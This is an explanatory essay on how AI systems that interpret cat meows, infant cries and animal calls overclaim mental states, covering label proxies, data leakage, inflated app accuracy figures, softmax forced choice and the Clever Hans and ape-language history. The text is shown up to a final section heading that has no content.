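# Unwarranted mental-state attribution by AI systems that interpret animals, infants and non-speaking patients

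## What interpreter models claim, and when a claim about a mind is unwarranted

An interpreter model is an AI system that takes a signal from an animal or a person and outputs a label or text about what the signal means. Developers have built such systems for cat meows, dolphin whistles, babies' cries, and the movements and brain signals of people who cannot speak. Unlike someone dictating to a phone, the animal or person who produced the signal usually cannot correct a wrong output.

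An unwarranted attribution is a claim about a mental state that goes beyond what the signal and the testing behind the system can support. The system, or the people relying on it, can also make the opposite error and miss a feeling or message that is there.

In May 2026 the Hangzhou startup Meng Xiaoyi began taking preorders for a 799-yuan ($118) device that a pet wears around its neck. The company claims that the device recognises vocalisations, emotions and behaviour with nearly 95% accuracy. *Controversial 'AI-Powered Pet Translator' Boasts a 95% Accurracy Rate* (Spooky, 2026) reported more than 10,000 reservations, along with online complaints that the company had offered cute videos but no data. Even with data, a 95% accuracy figure would mean little unless readers knew what the device had claimed each time it was counted as right.

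### Six outputs for one meow

Suppose a microphone on a cat's collar picks up a single meow. An interpreter model could output any of the following.

| Level of claim | Example output | Evidence the output needs |
|---|---|---|
| A call occurred | "Meow, 18:52" | Recordings that people have checked by ear, including sounds easily confused with a meow |
| Who called | "This is Koda" | Calls from known cats, with test calls from other days and from strangers |
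| Context | "Waiting for food" | A record of what was going on, and tests on cats absent from the training data |
| Arousal and valence | "Agitated, unpleasant" | A measure of the state that does not come from the sound, such as heart rate or what the cat does to end the situation |
| Named need or emotion | "Hungry" | Something that separates this state from others with the same arousal and valence |
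| Full sentence | "You're late with my dinner again" | Evidence for each part of the sentence, and against other sentences that would fit as well |

Arousal is how activated a state is, from drowsy to frantic, and valence is whether it is pleasant or unpleasant. Fear and rage are both unpleasant and high in arousal, so an output that gives only arousal and valence is a weaker claim than the output "afraid".

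The claims in the top half of the table concern whether a call occurred, who made it and what was going on. A camera could settle all of these, and none concerns the cat's mind. The evidence on cats is strongest for these claims. Russo, Schild and Knörnschild (2025), in *Meows encode less individual information than purrs*, recorded cats in Berlin homes and shelters and reduced each call to ten numbers describing its spectrum. A statistical classifier then matched 65.2% of 276 meows to the correct cat out of 14, compared with about 7% by chance. It was more accurate with purrs. However, it could only choose among the cats in its data, so it would have identified a neighbour's cat as one of them.

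In *Automatic Classification of Cat Vocalizations Emitted in Different Contexts*, Ntalampiras, Ludovico and colleagues (2019) collected 448 recordings from 21 cats wearing Bluetooth microphones on their collars. The cats were recorded in three situations. In one, the owner began the usual feeding routine but withheld the food for five minutes. In another, the cat was alone in an unfamiliar room, and in the third, the owner brushed it. The best classifier identified the situation correctly 95.94% of the time, compared with 49% for always answering "isolation".

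The score may still partly reflect a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data without reflecting what the label is about. The paper describes ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the recordings serves once as the test set, but does not state that all of one cat's calls stayed in the same tenth. If they did not, the model could use the cat's identity to help predict the label. The only unneutered male European Shorthair in the data contributed five meows, all while waiting for food, and the only unneutered male Maine Coon contributed fifteen, none while waiting for food. These 20 recordings out of 448 cannot explain the whole score, but they show how a cat's identity could predict the label.

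People do much worse than the classifier. Prato-Previde, Cannas and colleagues (2020), in *What's in a Meow?*, played meows from the same Milan project to 225 volunteers and asked them to pick among the same three situations. On the most typical meow from each situation, the listeners gave 225 right answers out of 675, the one third expected from guessing. On atypical meows they did worse than guessing. Cat owners did somewhat better than others. These results are discouraging for plans to train a system on human judgements of what a stranger's cat wants.

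Claims about arousal begin to describe the animal's internal state. *Vocal correlates of sender-identity and arousal in the isolation calls* (Scheumann, Roser and colleagues, 2012) compared the calls of 18 kittens, separated from their mothers and littermates, when they were left alone and when an experimenter handled them. Handled kittens gave longer calls (an average of 707 milliseconds, compared with 566), at shorter intervals and at a lower pitch. The researchers assumed that handling raised arousal and did not measure it. The assumption is reasonable, but handling could also affect a kitten's calls for reasons other than arousal.

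Claims about valence are shakier. Two overlapping research teams working with the Milan recordings knew for certain what situation each cat was in, but that did not tell them whether the cat was enjoying it. Ntalampiras and colleagues, discussing their classifier's errors, treat waiting for food as positive and expect brushing to be mainly negative, though they allow that some cats may like it. Prato-Previde and colleagues report that listeners heard brushing as the most positive of the three situations, and they point out that cats kept waiting for food yawned and licked their lips, which are signs of stress and frustration.

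Across all answers, the listeners' emotional descriptions did not differ clearly between situations. A pattern appeared only when the researchers limited the analysis to meows that listeners had already matched to the right situation. A listener who has just ticked "isolation" will probably tick "frightened" as well, so those ratings may reflect what people think about isolation more than anything they heard.

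Calling a cat "hungry" is a stronger claim than saying it is "waiting for food". The ten Maine Coons in the Milan project had dry food available at all times and were waiting for their canned meal, so they may not have been hungry. To support "hungry", researchers would have to vary the hours since the last meal while keeping the kitchen routine the same, and show that the call changed. Many owners similarly take purring as a sign of contentment, but Russo and colleagues note that cats also purr under stress, in pain and near death.

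A full sentence adds an addressee, a tense, a grievance and a tone, and the studies above give no evidence for any of them. The talking buttons that some owners give their dogs show the same problem without any AI. *We're now close to cracking the secret language of animals* (Pilcher, 2026) describes Mr Waffles, a Yorkshire terrier who presses a button loaded with a swear word when his owner disagrees that he is hungry, but a human chose that word. Research led by Federico Rossano at the University of California San Diego found that many dogs respond appropriately to button words, for example by looking at the door at "outside", whoever presses the button. Critics reply that this doesn't establish what the word means to the dog. The response is evidence of a learned link between a sound and an outcome, but not of the full sentence a viewer hears.

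### Unwarranted is different from wrong

Suppose an app that interprets a cat's meows outputs "hungry" for every sound it picks up between 6:30 and 7:00 in the evening. If the cat is fed at seven, the app will often be right. But it would give the same output for a squeaking hinge, so its answer doesn't depend on anything in the meow. The attribution is therefore unwarranted even when the cat is hungry.

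A claim can also be warranted but false. "Probably Koda", from a classifier like the one in Berlin, will be false about one time in three. If the output includes that error rate and the caller is one of the cats in the training set, the claim is warranted even when it is false. Counting correct outputs alone can't show whether a claim is warranted, because warrant depends on whether the evidence supports the output, not on whether the output matches the cat.

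Evidence for a weaker claim in the table does not establish the stronger claims below it. A score of 95.94% for telling three situations apart does not measure how often the label "hungry" is correct. Results also may not hold for other populations, since a test on adult pets at home is weak evidence about feral cats or kittens. Evidence from outside the signal can help. An empty bowl and the time of day, for example, are good reasons to think a cat wants dinner. But an interpreter should not present a conclusion based on the time of day as a translation of the meow.

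Negative outputs also need support. "No sign of distress" is a claim about a mind, and a system with no data on distressed animals of the species in question is no more justified in reporting it than in reporting "distressed".

### Why nobody can simply ask

The usual way to check a claim about what a speaking adult feels or means is to ask them. People misreport their own states, but their answers give the tester evidence separate from the signal under study. Animals, infants and many patients cannot give such answers, for reasons that differ by group.

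Humans and animals have never shared a language, so researchers rely on behaviour, above all on playback experiments. They play recorded or synthetic calls to animals and measure whether the responses match what the proposed meaning predicts. Pilcher describes how Laela Sayigh of the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution uses this method with the bottlenose dolphins of Sarasota Bay. Her team had logged more than 250 signature whistles, which work rather like names, and then found that around half the whistles of free-swimming dolphins were something else, including 20 types that several dolphins shared. To find out what those were for, the team played sounds underwater and watched the reactions from drones.

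Yovel and Rechavi (2023) argue in *AI and the Doctor Dolittle challenge* that any context an AI system extracts from animal sounds by itself needs this sort of validation, because the algorithms use whatever information is available and readily find spurious correlations. They add that human interpreters will always be biased by their own *Umwelt*, the world as a species perceives it.

Infants belong to our own species and have a nervous system and face built like an adult's, so the analogy from our own case is much closer than it is for animals. They will talk within a couple of years, but they won't be able to explain a cry from their first month. Caregivers instead feed or change the baby and see whether the crying stops, and infant cry apps rely on that kind of clue. A newborn may also have no state as specific as the app's label, and may only be in distress.

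Of the three groups, non-speaking patients vary most. A person with near-total paralysis may have intact language and intend a particular sentence, and can accept or reject the model's output if they can reliably blink or move their eyes. Someone with advanced dementia or a severe brain injury may not be able to confirm anything. Others have never spoken but understand far more than the people around them suppose.

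If a model translates a cat's meow as "I missed you", it has probably invented a sentence where there was none. Translating a paralysed patient's signal as "I am comfortable" may replace a real message with an invented one. People had the same worry about facilitated communication, in which a helper physically supports a person as they spell, long before they had it about language models.

### Clever Hans and the signing apes

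In the early 1900s, a Berlin horse named Hans drew crowds by tapping out answers to arithmetic problems with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested him, varying whether the questioner knew the answer and whether Hans could see the questioner. Hans was nearly always right when he could see a questioner who knew the answer, and he failed otherwise. Pfungst found that Hans was skillfully reading slight, involuntary movements that questioners made with their heads and bodies when the taps reached the right number, rather than doing the arithmetic himself.

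Pfungst's blind tests did not stop the same thing from happening again with apes. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) retells that history as a warning to researchers who study whether AI systems scheme. (It describes the cue for Hans as a breath out, which differs from Pfungst's account.) In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began raising a chimpanzee, Washoe, almost as a child and taught her 132 signs. Her signing "water bird" on first seeing a swan became famous as evidence that she could combine words to make new meanings. Francine Patterson credited the gorilla Koko with over a thousand signs. Much of the evidence came from trainers who loved the animals, interpreted their signs and wrote down the most impressive ones. No one had worked out how often a chimpanzee that knows "water" and "bird" would produce the pair near a lake by chance.

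Herbert Terrace of Columbia University initially hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for wild apes. He recorded Nim's sessions and counted the signs Nim made. When he reviewed the videos, he found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted Nim to make signs that suited the moment. He then looked for another explanation for the long strings of signs and proposed that Nim had learned to keep signing for things he liked until he got them. Nim's longest utterance, sixteen signs, began "Give orange me give eat orange" and continued similarly. It is strong evidence that Nim wanted an orange, but it has none of the structure of a sentence.

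Summerfield and colleagues treat the whole ape-language programme as a failure, and funding did collapse after Terrace published. But his recordings are, strictly, evidence only about Nim. For Washoe and Koko, the missing controls show that the strong claims lacked support, not that they were false.

Luke Rendell, a marine mammal researcher at St Andrews, thinks that talk of decoding animal communication as a matter of "when" and not "if" recalls earlier overreach that damaged the field's credibility, according to bdnews24.com's *Can AI really help us 'talk' to animals?* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article. Press reports also disagree. In November 2026 Pilcher wrote that humanity was on the cusp of meaningful conversation with animals, while Euronews' *Can AI help us talk to animals?* (2026) called translation "a distant prospect".

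### Anthropomorphism and anthropodenial

The standard defence against reading too much into animals is Morgan's canon, the rule that we should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one will account for it. The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan set out the rule in 1894. His dog Tony could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with the back of his head, and a visitor might have thought Tony understood latches. Morgan attributed the behaviour to a lucky accident that became a habit through repetition. Tony kept using this clumsy method for the rest of his life, and Morgan could not teach him to use his muzzle instead, even with biscuits as a reward.

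Morgan thought the human mind was the only starting point available for understanding an animal's, and he wanted people to use it with discipline. Later writers often took his canon as a ban on talk of animal minds, which Wynne (2007), in *What are Animals?*, shows is a misreading. Wynne goes further than Morgan and would drop mental terms from the science altogether. He argues that mental states cannot be studied objectively, and that calling a behaviour "jealousy" names it without explaining it.

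The primatologist Frans de Waal made the best-known case on the other side in *Are we in anthropodenial?* (1997), coining the word for "a blindness to the humanlike characteristics of other animals". He turned the sceptics' argument from simplicity against them. If two closely related species act alike, the simplest assumption is that similar mental processes lie behind the behaviour, and the sceptic has to posit a difference. His example was Binti Jua, a gorilla at Brookfield Zoo near Chicago who picked up a three-year-old boy after he fell into the enclosure, patted his back and carried him to a door. Some scientists suggested that a confused maternal instinct explained this. De Waal replied that nobody looks for such explanations when a person rescues a dog.

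Frans de Waal did not defend every attribution of mental states to animals. A grinning rhesus monkey looks delighted to someone who knows only human faces, but primatologists know from long observation that the grin signals submission. De Waal treated an attribution as a source of hypotheses. If chimpanzees seem to give false alarms to distract others from stolen food, a researcher can call it deception, work out what deception would predict, and test those predictions. The psychologist Gordon Burghardt had proposed much the same in 1991 under the name "critical anthropomorphism". In later years de Waal told the Association for Psychological Science, in *Why Anthropomorphism Is Not a Scientific Sin*, that in his personal view every human emotion has a parallel in animals.

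De Waal's position is stronger than Wynne's on the point that matters for interpreter models. A hypothesis about a state that nobody can observe directly can still lead to predictions that fail, and Wynne's objection, applied strictly, would also rule out talk of pain in a newborn. But de Waal's defence covers only hypotheses that someone goes on to test. An app that shows a pet owner the word "jealous" presents an untested hypothesis as a result. De Waal's argument from relatedness also weakens as animals become more distant from humans. It is strongest for apes, weaker for cats, and weaker still for bats and star-nosed moles, where he concedes the difficulty.

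*For a semiotic of opacity* (Zengiaro, 2025) raises a different objection, that animal signals get their meaning from the body and setting that produce them, and that AI translation forces human linguistic categories onto them. The argument is based on the theory of signs rather than experiments. It is strongest against translating signals into full sentences and hardly applies to identifying the caller.

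Observers can deny mental states to people as well as to animals. *Advocating Mindful Anthropomorphism* treats anthropodenial as the converse of anthropomorphism and links it to dehumanisation, the same denial directed at people. Patients who cannot speak are vulnerable to this. A cautious reading of Morgan's canon would class a conscious but motionless person as unaware until somebody found a test that the person could pass, even though the same caution looks like good method with a dog at a gate.

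## Infant cries: labels that record a caregiver's guess

*Cry Analyzer*, a Japanese phone app, records a crying baby and reports whether the baby is, for example, hungry or sleepy. Its developer, FIRSTASCENT, says more than 3 million people have used it, and the App Store listing gives its accuracy as over 80%. But when researchers in Saint-Étienne, France, tested both software and trained adults on tens of thousands of cries, neither could reliably tell hunger from discomfort or loneliness. These results differ mostly because of where the labels come from and how developers test their systems.

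### From a recording to the word "hungry"

Cry classifiers work in much the same way. *LMU-Based Sequential Learning and Posterior Ensemble Fusion for Cross-Domain Infant Cry Classification* (Jazaeri, Dajani and colleagues, 2026) describes one that researchers at the University of Ottawa built with a colleague from the cry-analysis company Crynostics. A phone records the baby, and a first program removes adult speech, television and silence. A second program cuts the rest into overlapping 30-millisecond slices and reduces each slice to 273 numbers. Of these, 257 give the spectrum, meaning how much energy the sound has at each frequency, and 13 summarise the spectrum's overall shape on a frequency scale modelled on human hearing. The last three are the pitch, a confidence score for the pitch estimate, and the energy of the sound wave. Other teams also measure roughness, a flutter in loudness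 between 30 and 150 times a second that makes a voice sound harsh.

A neural network detects patterns in this grid of numbers, and a further layer tracks how they change during the cry. The network then outputs a probability for each of a fixed list of labels, such as "hungry", "sleepy" and "awake". The app shows the parent the most probable label.

The network learns which patterns go with "hungry" from recordings that already carry that label. Nobody can observe hunger in a newborn directly, so developers use a proxy label, a recordable stand-in for the state. In practice, "hungry" means either that a caregiver thought the baby was hungry or that feeding stopped the crying. The startup Cappella had doctors and nurses label its training cries from context and visual cues, according to Freethink's *Cappella's AI translates baby cries to help sleep-deprived parents*. Professionals may guess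 better than tired parents, but their labels are also guesses about the baby's state.

Labels can be wrong whether they record what calmed the baby or what the caregiver thought was the matter. Sucking calms young babies whether or not they are hungry, so a cold or lonely baby who is picked up and fed may be labelled "hungry". A caregiver's opinion may depend more on the time than on the sound of the cry. The caregiver has usually heard the cry too, so a model trained on these opinions could learn how adults tend to label certain cries without learning anything about the baby.

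Wu (2026), in *How Far Do Foundation Models Transfer to Infant Signals?*, found direct evidence of unreliable labels in four public cry datasets. In 349 cases, identical audio carried different labels in different datasets, and 292 of those conflicts were over whether the cry meant "hungry". Wu could not establish how many conflicts arose from someone relabelling the recording and how many from someone copying and renaming files. Either way, a model trained on the combined data would be trained on contradictory labels.

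Once a proxy label enters a benchmark, people can easily forget that it is a proxy. *ChildVox* (2026), a test suite for audio models, includes a prompt that asks for the most likely cause of a cry. The prompt defines hunger as a "cry pattern associated with feeding need", which assumes that such a pattern exists.

### What 39,201 cries revealed

Lockhart-Bouron, Anikin and colleagues (2023), in *Infant cries convey both stable and dynamic information about age and identity*, tested that assumption. They placed recorders in the bedrooms of 24 healthy babies for 48 hours at a time, at ages from 15 days to three and a half months, and collected about 3,600 hours of sound. For each bout of crying, the parents wrote down when it began, what they thought was wrong, what they tried and what finally worked. The researchers kept the 676 cleanest of 3,308 bouts and used software to split them into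 single cries, averaging a little under a second each. They then removed cries that parents attributed to pain, to rarer causes or to nothing they could identify. Of the 39,201 cries that remained, 15,609 were labelled "isolation", 13,095 "hunger" and 10,497 "discomfort".

The label came from the action that stopped the crying. It matched the parents' own explanation in 75% of cases, so if a parent wrote "hunger", feeding usually worked. The team took this as a sign that the parents' judgements were fairly valid, but the two measures aren't independent. A parent who suspects hunger will probably offer milk first, and if the baby settles, nobody finds out whether a cuddle would have worked too.

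The researchers described each cry with ten measurements, including pitch, roughness and duration, and trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. They kept all cries from a recording session in either the training data or the test data, never both. The model predicted the right cause 36% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among three causes. When they used the parents' explanations as labels instead, the figure was 35%.

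Each baby might still have its own distinct cry for each cause, which a parent could learn. Giving the model each baby's identity raised its accuracy to 43%, but part of that gain may have come from some babies crying more often for one cause than others did. Models trained and tested on a single baby averaged 38% accuracy, with an uncertainty range of 17% to 65%, which is too wide to rule out that some babies have such distinct cries.

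People did no better than the software. In one experiment, 146 adults, half of them parents, rated one baby's cries to get used to them, then sorted 30 new cries from the same baby by cause. They were right 34.8% of the time. Another 102 adults, who practised on 69 cries and were told the correct label after each one, were right 35.4% of the time. Parents were no more accurate than non-parents in either group. All the cries came from six-week-old boys, so the result may not hold for older babies.

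From the same ten measurements of a single cry, the model picked the right baby out of 24 about 28% of the time, against 4% for guessing, and the right age group out of four about 40% of the time, against 25%. Useless measurements therefore can't explain its failure to identify the cause of a cry. Lockhart-Bouron and colleagues conclude that a cry probably expresses the degree of a baby's distress rather than its cause.

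Some doubt remains, because wrong labels could hide a real difference between causes, and cutting bouts into single cries discards their rhythm and pauses. In *Speech transformer models for extracting information from baby cries*, Bonafos, Rouch and colleagues (2025), from the same laboratory, partly addressed the second problem by using longer stretches of the home recordings, 51 seconds on average. They used five large neural networks already trained on speech or other sounds. They trained on all the babies except one, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for every baby. Accuracy on the three causes rose to between 41% and 46%, and two of the five networks met the team's criterion for beating chance. The researchers still doubt that the networks identified causes. For example, if hungry babies are on average a little more upset than lonely ones, a network that detects only distress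 will beat chance at naming the cause.

The best recent result for named states comes from Jazaeri and colleagues, who also kept babies or recording sessions apart. Their classifier had a macro-F1 score of 0.76 out of 1 at separating "hungry", "sleepy" and "awake" in babies up to three months old. Macro-F1 averages the scores for each label, so rare labels count as much as common ones. The result is well above guessing, but "sleepy" and "awake" are mostly claims about arousal, which are weaker than claims about a named need, and drowsy babies probably don't cry exactly like alert ones. When the team tested the classifier on a second dataset, its score fell to 0.26. A classifier trained on the second dataset scored 0.78 there and 0.27 on the first. The two datasets use partly different labels, which accounts for some of the drop, but a parent who downloads an app is also using it on cries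 from outside its training data.

### Pain has a better label and a clearer sound

Parents in the home study attributed only about 0.2% of cries to pain, too few to analyse, so the negative result does not cover pain. Pain researchers can also use a better label, because they know when a nurse or doctor has just pricked the baby with a needle.

For *Pain cues override identity cues in baby cries*, Corvin, Fauchon and colleagues (2024) recorded 22 two-month-olds during vaccinations and while their parents bathed or dressed them. Average pitch did not differ clearly between the two situations, but the pain cries were noisier and varied more widely in pitch. Babies in pain also sounded more alike. A classifier choosing among 18 babies identified the right one in 103 of 184 discomfort cries but only 17 of 72 pain cries. The team had fewer pain cries to train on, which may explain part of the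 difference, but a classifier trained on the larger set of discomfort cries did just as badly at identifying babies from their pain cries.

Pain plausibly changes how a cry sounds because it tightens the vocal folds and pushes air through them harder, which makes them vibrate irregularly. *Nonlinear acoustic phenomena affect the perception of pain in human baby cries* (Corvin, Massenet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether adults hear this irregularity as pain. The study used synthetic copies of ten bath-time cries, adding one kind of irregularity at a time and leaving everything else unchanged. Adding "chaos", the harshest kind, raised listeners' pain ratings by about 11 points on a 100-point scale.

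That experiment shows what makes a cry sound painful to an adult, which is different from what the baby feels. The team also found at least one irregularity in 84% of the individual cries babies gave at the moment of injection and in 71% of the milder cries from baths and changes of clothes, so an alarm triggered by any irregularity would go off for most of the milder cries too.

Siloé Corvin's group reported in *Adults learn to identify pain in babies' cries* (2022) that people with no experience of childcare could not tell vaccination cries from bath cries. They were right 53.4% of the time, barely better than chance, according to UConn's *Can Adults Tell When a Baby is Crying in Pain?*, a summary of the study. Parents of children under two were right 71.2% of the time with a baby whose ordinary cries they had already heard and 64.2% with an unfamiliar baby. This is good evidence that cries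 carry information about pain. It also means that an inexperienced carer could mistake a baby's pain for fussing, an error that a reliable pain detector would help prevent.

Software has had mixed results. Bonafos and colleagues also tested their networks on babies left out of the training data. In one dataset of 25 babies, the networks separated pain from non-pain cries with 68% to 80% accuracy. In a second dataset, with only two cries per baby, none of their five networks clearly beat chance.

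In these studies, a classifier could learn to recognise the room rather than the cry. The 2024 study recorded pain cries in a doctor's office and discomfort cries at the baby's home. The synthetic cries rule out this problem for human listeners but not for software. A vaccination also involves fright and restraint, and comparing it with a bath can't separate those from pain. "Severe distress, possibly pain" is therefore a fair output for a well-tested system. The evidence on the broader question of valence is stronger still. Lindová, Špinka and Nováková (2015), in *Decoding of Baby Calls*, found that adults could tell almost perfectly whether an older infant's vocalisation came from a pleasant or an unpleasant situation.

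### How an app reaches 95%

The advertised figures are far higher than anything in the home study. Takayuki Hashimoto's *BabyTranslator* (2024) is advertised as 86.7% accurate "in backtesting", which normally means scoring a model on recordings the developer already has. MWM's *Cry Analyzer · Baby Translator* reproduces a screenshot from the store listing of another developer, BabyReco, that shows 95%. None of these listings, nor First Ascent's, describes a test that a reader could check. Outsiders can't say exactly how the companies got these figures, but published research shows several ways to get similar ones from a system that can't identify causes.

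The easiest way to get a high score is to use lopsided data. Donate A Cry, one of the most familiar datasets in the field, is a public collection of 457 clips contributed by volunteers. Bonafos and colleagues' networks scored 84% to 86% on it when identifying the cause of a cry, about twice what the same networks scored on the home recordings. They call the Donate A Cry result unreliable because the dataset does not record which baby is crying, so they could not separate the recordings by baby.

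The labels are also very unevenly distributed. Wu reports that a program giving every clip the most common of four labels would have a macro-F1 of 0.228. If that label covers a share *p* of the clips, its own F1 score is 2*p*/(1 + *p*) and the other three labels score zero, so the average is 0.228 when *p* ≈ 0.84. A program that answered "hungry" to every clip would therefore be right about 84% of the time. Of the six systems Wu trained on this dataset, three had a lower macro-F1 than that program, and the best reached only 0.318.

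A model can also score highly because the same baby appears in the training and test data. Suppose one family uploads twelve cries and tags them all "hungry". If nine go into training and three into the test, a model can recognise the baby's voice and repeat the label. Voices are easy to recognise, as the home study showed. Recordings made on the same day also share a room, a microphone and perhaps the hum of a fridge. Bonafos and colleagues identified babies in the home recordings with up to 72% accuracy, but they don't describe keeping recording sessions separate between training and test. Lockhart-Bouron and colleagues had reached 28% with sessions kept apart. Longer clips and stronger networks must explain some of that difference, but shared background noise could also contribute.

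Developers often cut one cry into several clips, or make extra training clips by altering the pitch or adding noise. Jazaeri and colleagues warn that even clips from the same cry can then end up in both the training and test sets. Wu removed 1,247 duplicate files, which left only 1,496 clips, and found that one supposedly separate dataset was largely a repackaging of Donate A Cry. After this cleaning, one dataset still had 13 pairs of identical recordings with one copy in the training set and the other in the test set. Wu also found 157 near-identical pairs shared between Donate A Cry and another dataset. Training on several datasets together, with their labels converted to a common scheme, gave better results than training on a single dataset in all four of Wu's comparisons. But Wu did not rerun those comparisons without the near-identical pairs, so the gain may be overstated.

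Even with properly separated training and test data, a test would still measure agreement with the labels. If the labels are parents' opinions, an app that scores 95% has matched those opinions 95% of the time, which is of limited use to a parent who wants to check their own.

Some developers have relied on users to judge whether their product was right. A Taiwanese team announced that its Infant Cries Translator was 92% accurate for babies under two weeks old, and Gadgets 360's *New App Claims It Can Tell What Baby's Cries Actually Mean* quotes one of its lead researchers as saying that this was "according to the feedback from users". The paediatrician Clay Jones, writing for Science-Based Medicine, criticised this claim and an older one for a device called the Cry Translator. In the older study, one of the device's developers used it on 104 infants, followed its advice, and counted the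 answer as correct if the baby calmed down, which happened 96% of the time. But nearly all the recommended remedies involved feeding, holding, rocking or talking to the baby, and any of these may calm a baby who is crying for some other reason. If feeding settled 85% of crying newborns whatever the cause, an app that always answered "hungry" would appear 85% accurate on this kind of test.

In the Taiwanese figures, accuracy fell with age, from 92% in the first two weeks to 77% at four months. Jones's explanation also fits this decline, since younger babies are easier to soothe by simple handling. A fairer trial would give some parents the app's answer and others a random one, and compare how quickly the babies settled.

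User feedback can also reinforce the model's error. First Ascent invites parents to report the baby's state so that the app can adapt to their child. A parent who reads "hungry", feeds the baby and sees the crying stop will probably confirm the label, and the app will then be more likely to give the same answer next time.

### When the label is a diagnosis

Medical cry analysis avoids the worst of these problems. Ubenwa, a company that grew out of the Montreal AI institute Mila, records newborns in hospitals mainly to detect birth asphyxia, a dangerous shortage of oxygen around the time of birth. Florent Voumard, its business operations lead, explains in MediaPost's *Waaa! Can We Now Understand What Baby Is Saying?* that the company's consumer app was a by-product.

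Doctors can diagnose asphyxia from blood tests and an examination without hearing the cry, so the label doesn't depend on what anybody thinks the cry means, and later tests can show that it was wrong. Asphyxia could plausibly change the cry, because lack of oxygen can injure the brain, which coordinates breathing with the muscles of the larynx during crying. "This baby may have asphyxia" is a claim about the body and attributes no thought or feeling to the baby. If the method works, a phone could flag sick newborns in places without a laboratory, and a false alarm would usually lead to an extra examination.

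A well-founded label doesn't fix the other problems. Sick babies often cry in intensive care, among machines, and healthy ones in quieter wards, so a classifier may again learn to recognise the background noise instead of the cry. Researchers still have to keep all of a baby's recordings in either the training set or the test set. Some older datasets also use categories that overlap. Lockhart-Bouron and colleagues point to the Baby Chillanto database, whose five categories are "deaf", "asphyxia", "normal", "hungry" and "pain", although a deaf baby can also be hungry. Voumard gave no accuracy figure for asphyxia in the interview. The systematic review *Advances in Infant Cry Paralinguistic Classification* found that 86.5% of the studies it covered had not deployed their system.

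Good hospital labels also don't guarantee good answers at home. Some of Ubenwa's recordings came with notes on what had just happened, such as a nurse pricking the baby for blood, which is a strong label for pain. The company then released an app that classifies cries as pain, hunger or discomfort. During two months of testing, it classed 45% of cries from users' babies as pain, whereas parents in the French home study attributed about 0.2% of cries to pain. People may reach for an app when the crying is unusually bad, and parents may overlook pain, so the true rate among Ubenwa's users could be well above 0.2%. But those two factors alone can't easily explain a gap of more than two hundredfold, and Voumard described no check on how many of the app users' babies were in pain.

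## Animal emotion classifiers: forced choice among human categories

Ubenwa's app could classify a baby's cry only as pain, hunger or discomfort. Animal emotion classifiers are also limited to a fixed set of labels. *Beyond Discrete Categories* (Huang and Situ, 2025) describes a system for dog sounds that chooses among eight: "fearful", "separation anxiety", "anxious", "territorial", "alert", "playful", "content" and "excited". None of these labels covers pain, hunger or a noise that did not come from a dog.

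### How a door slam becomes "anxious, 62%"

Most of these classifiers end in a function called softmax. The network first computes a score for each label, which can be positive or negative. Softmax raises e to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all the results. Every label on the list therefore gets a positive share, and the shares always add up to 100%, whatever the microphone picked up.

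Suppose an app with four labels picks up a door slam in an empty flat. With made-up scores, the arithmetic looks like this.

| Label | Score | e to the power of the score | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious | 2.0 | 7.39 | 62% |
| Territorial | 1.0 | 2.72 | 23% |
| Playful | 0.2 | 1.22 | 10% |
| Content | −0.5 | 0.61 | 5% |

An app that classifies barks by choosing from a fixed list of emotions might score a door slam highest on "anxious" because the slam is short, loud and harsh, like many of the anxious barks in the training data. The app then shows "anxious, 62%", although there is no dog at home. The 62% is only the share that "anxious" gets when every explanation not on the list is excluded, but an owner will probably read it as a 62% chance that the dog is anxious.

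Softmax also discards information about how well the sound matched any of the categories. Subtracting five from all four scores leaves the percentages unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores. A sound unlike anything in the training data can therefore still give one category 62%, or even 99%.

Developers can add a "none of these" label and train the network to apply it to door slams, televisions and traffic. They can also replace softmax with a separate yes-or-no score for each label, so that all the scores can be low at once. For *Towards Dog Bark Decoding* (2024), Abzaliev, Pérez Espinosa and Mihalcea divided recordings of pet dogs in Mexico into 16,789 short segments, of which 8,755 contained voices, cars or appliances but no dog. They could have used these segments for a "none of these" label, but left them out when they trained a model to identify the context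 of a bark. That was reasonable for a study of whether barks differ between contexts, but an app built the same way would assign a bark context to the sound of a television.

A classifier with a fixed list of emotions can also mislabel real dog sounds. If a dog whimpers in pain and "pain" isn't on the list, the classifier will return another label, perhaps "anxious" or, for a quiet whimper, "content". An owner who trusts the "content" label may put off calling a vet.

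### Labels taken from the situation

Researchers usually label an animal's call by the situation the animal was in. Like the labels on babies' cries, these labels are proxies, but they are better documented because the researchers often set up the situation themselves.

Briefer, Sypherd and colleagues (2022), in *Classification of pig calls produced from birth to slaughter*, pooled recordings from five research groups and analysed 7,414 calls from 411 pigs in 19 kinds of situation, including nursing, huddling, isolation, fights and castration. They assigned each situation a positive or negative valence by what they call "intuitive inference". A situation counted as negative if pigs avoid it and it would harm their chances of surviving and breeding in nature, and as positive if pigs seek it out and it would help those chances.

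Every call from a situation gets the same label. Few people would dispute "negative" for castration, but a piglet's squeal during nursing would be labelled positive even if a sibling had just pushed it off the teat. When the researchers mapped how their classifier grouped the calls, they found some calls among those of the opposite valence, and suggested that they might have assumed the wrong valence for some of them.

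The labels in *Machine learning algorithms can predict emotional valence across ungulate vocalizations* (Lefèvre, Sypherd and Briefer, 2025) are better supported. The study used 3,181 calls from cows, sheep, goats, pigs, wild boars, horses and Przewalski's horses. Earlier experiments had checked the valence of each situation against the animals' posture and movement and, for the domestic species, against physiological measures. A claim about valence needs this kind of evidence from outside the sound. The evidence isn't conclusive because, as Lefèvre and colleagues point out, physiology is a fairly direct guide to arousal, but valence is notoriously difficult to assess.

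Abzaliev and colleagues staged situations in the homes of 74 dogs. In some, an experimenter rang the doorbell repeatedly or pretended to attack the owner. In others, the owner got out the toys or went through the usual routine before a walk. Annotators labelled each segment according to the situation. Most labels describe an event, such as barking at a stranger, but a few, such as "sadness/anxiety barking", also name a feeling.

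### What else can produce a high score

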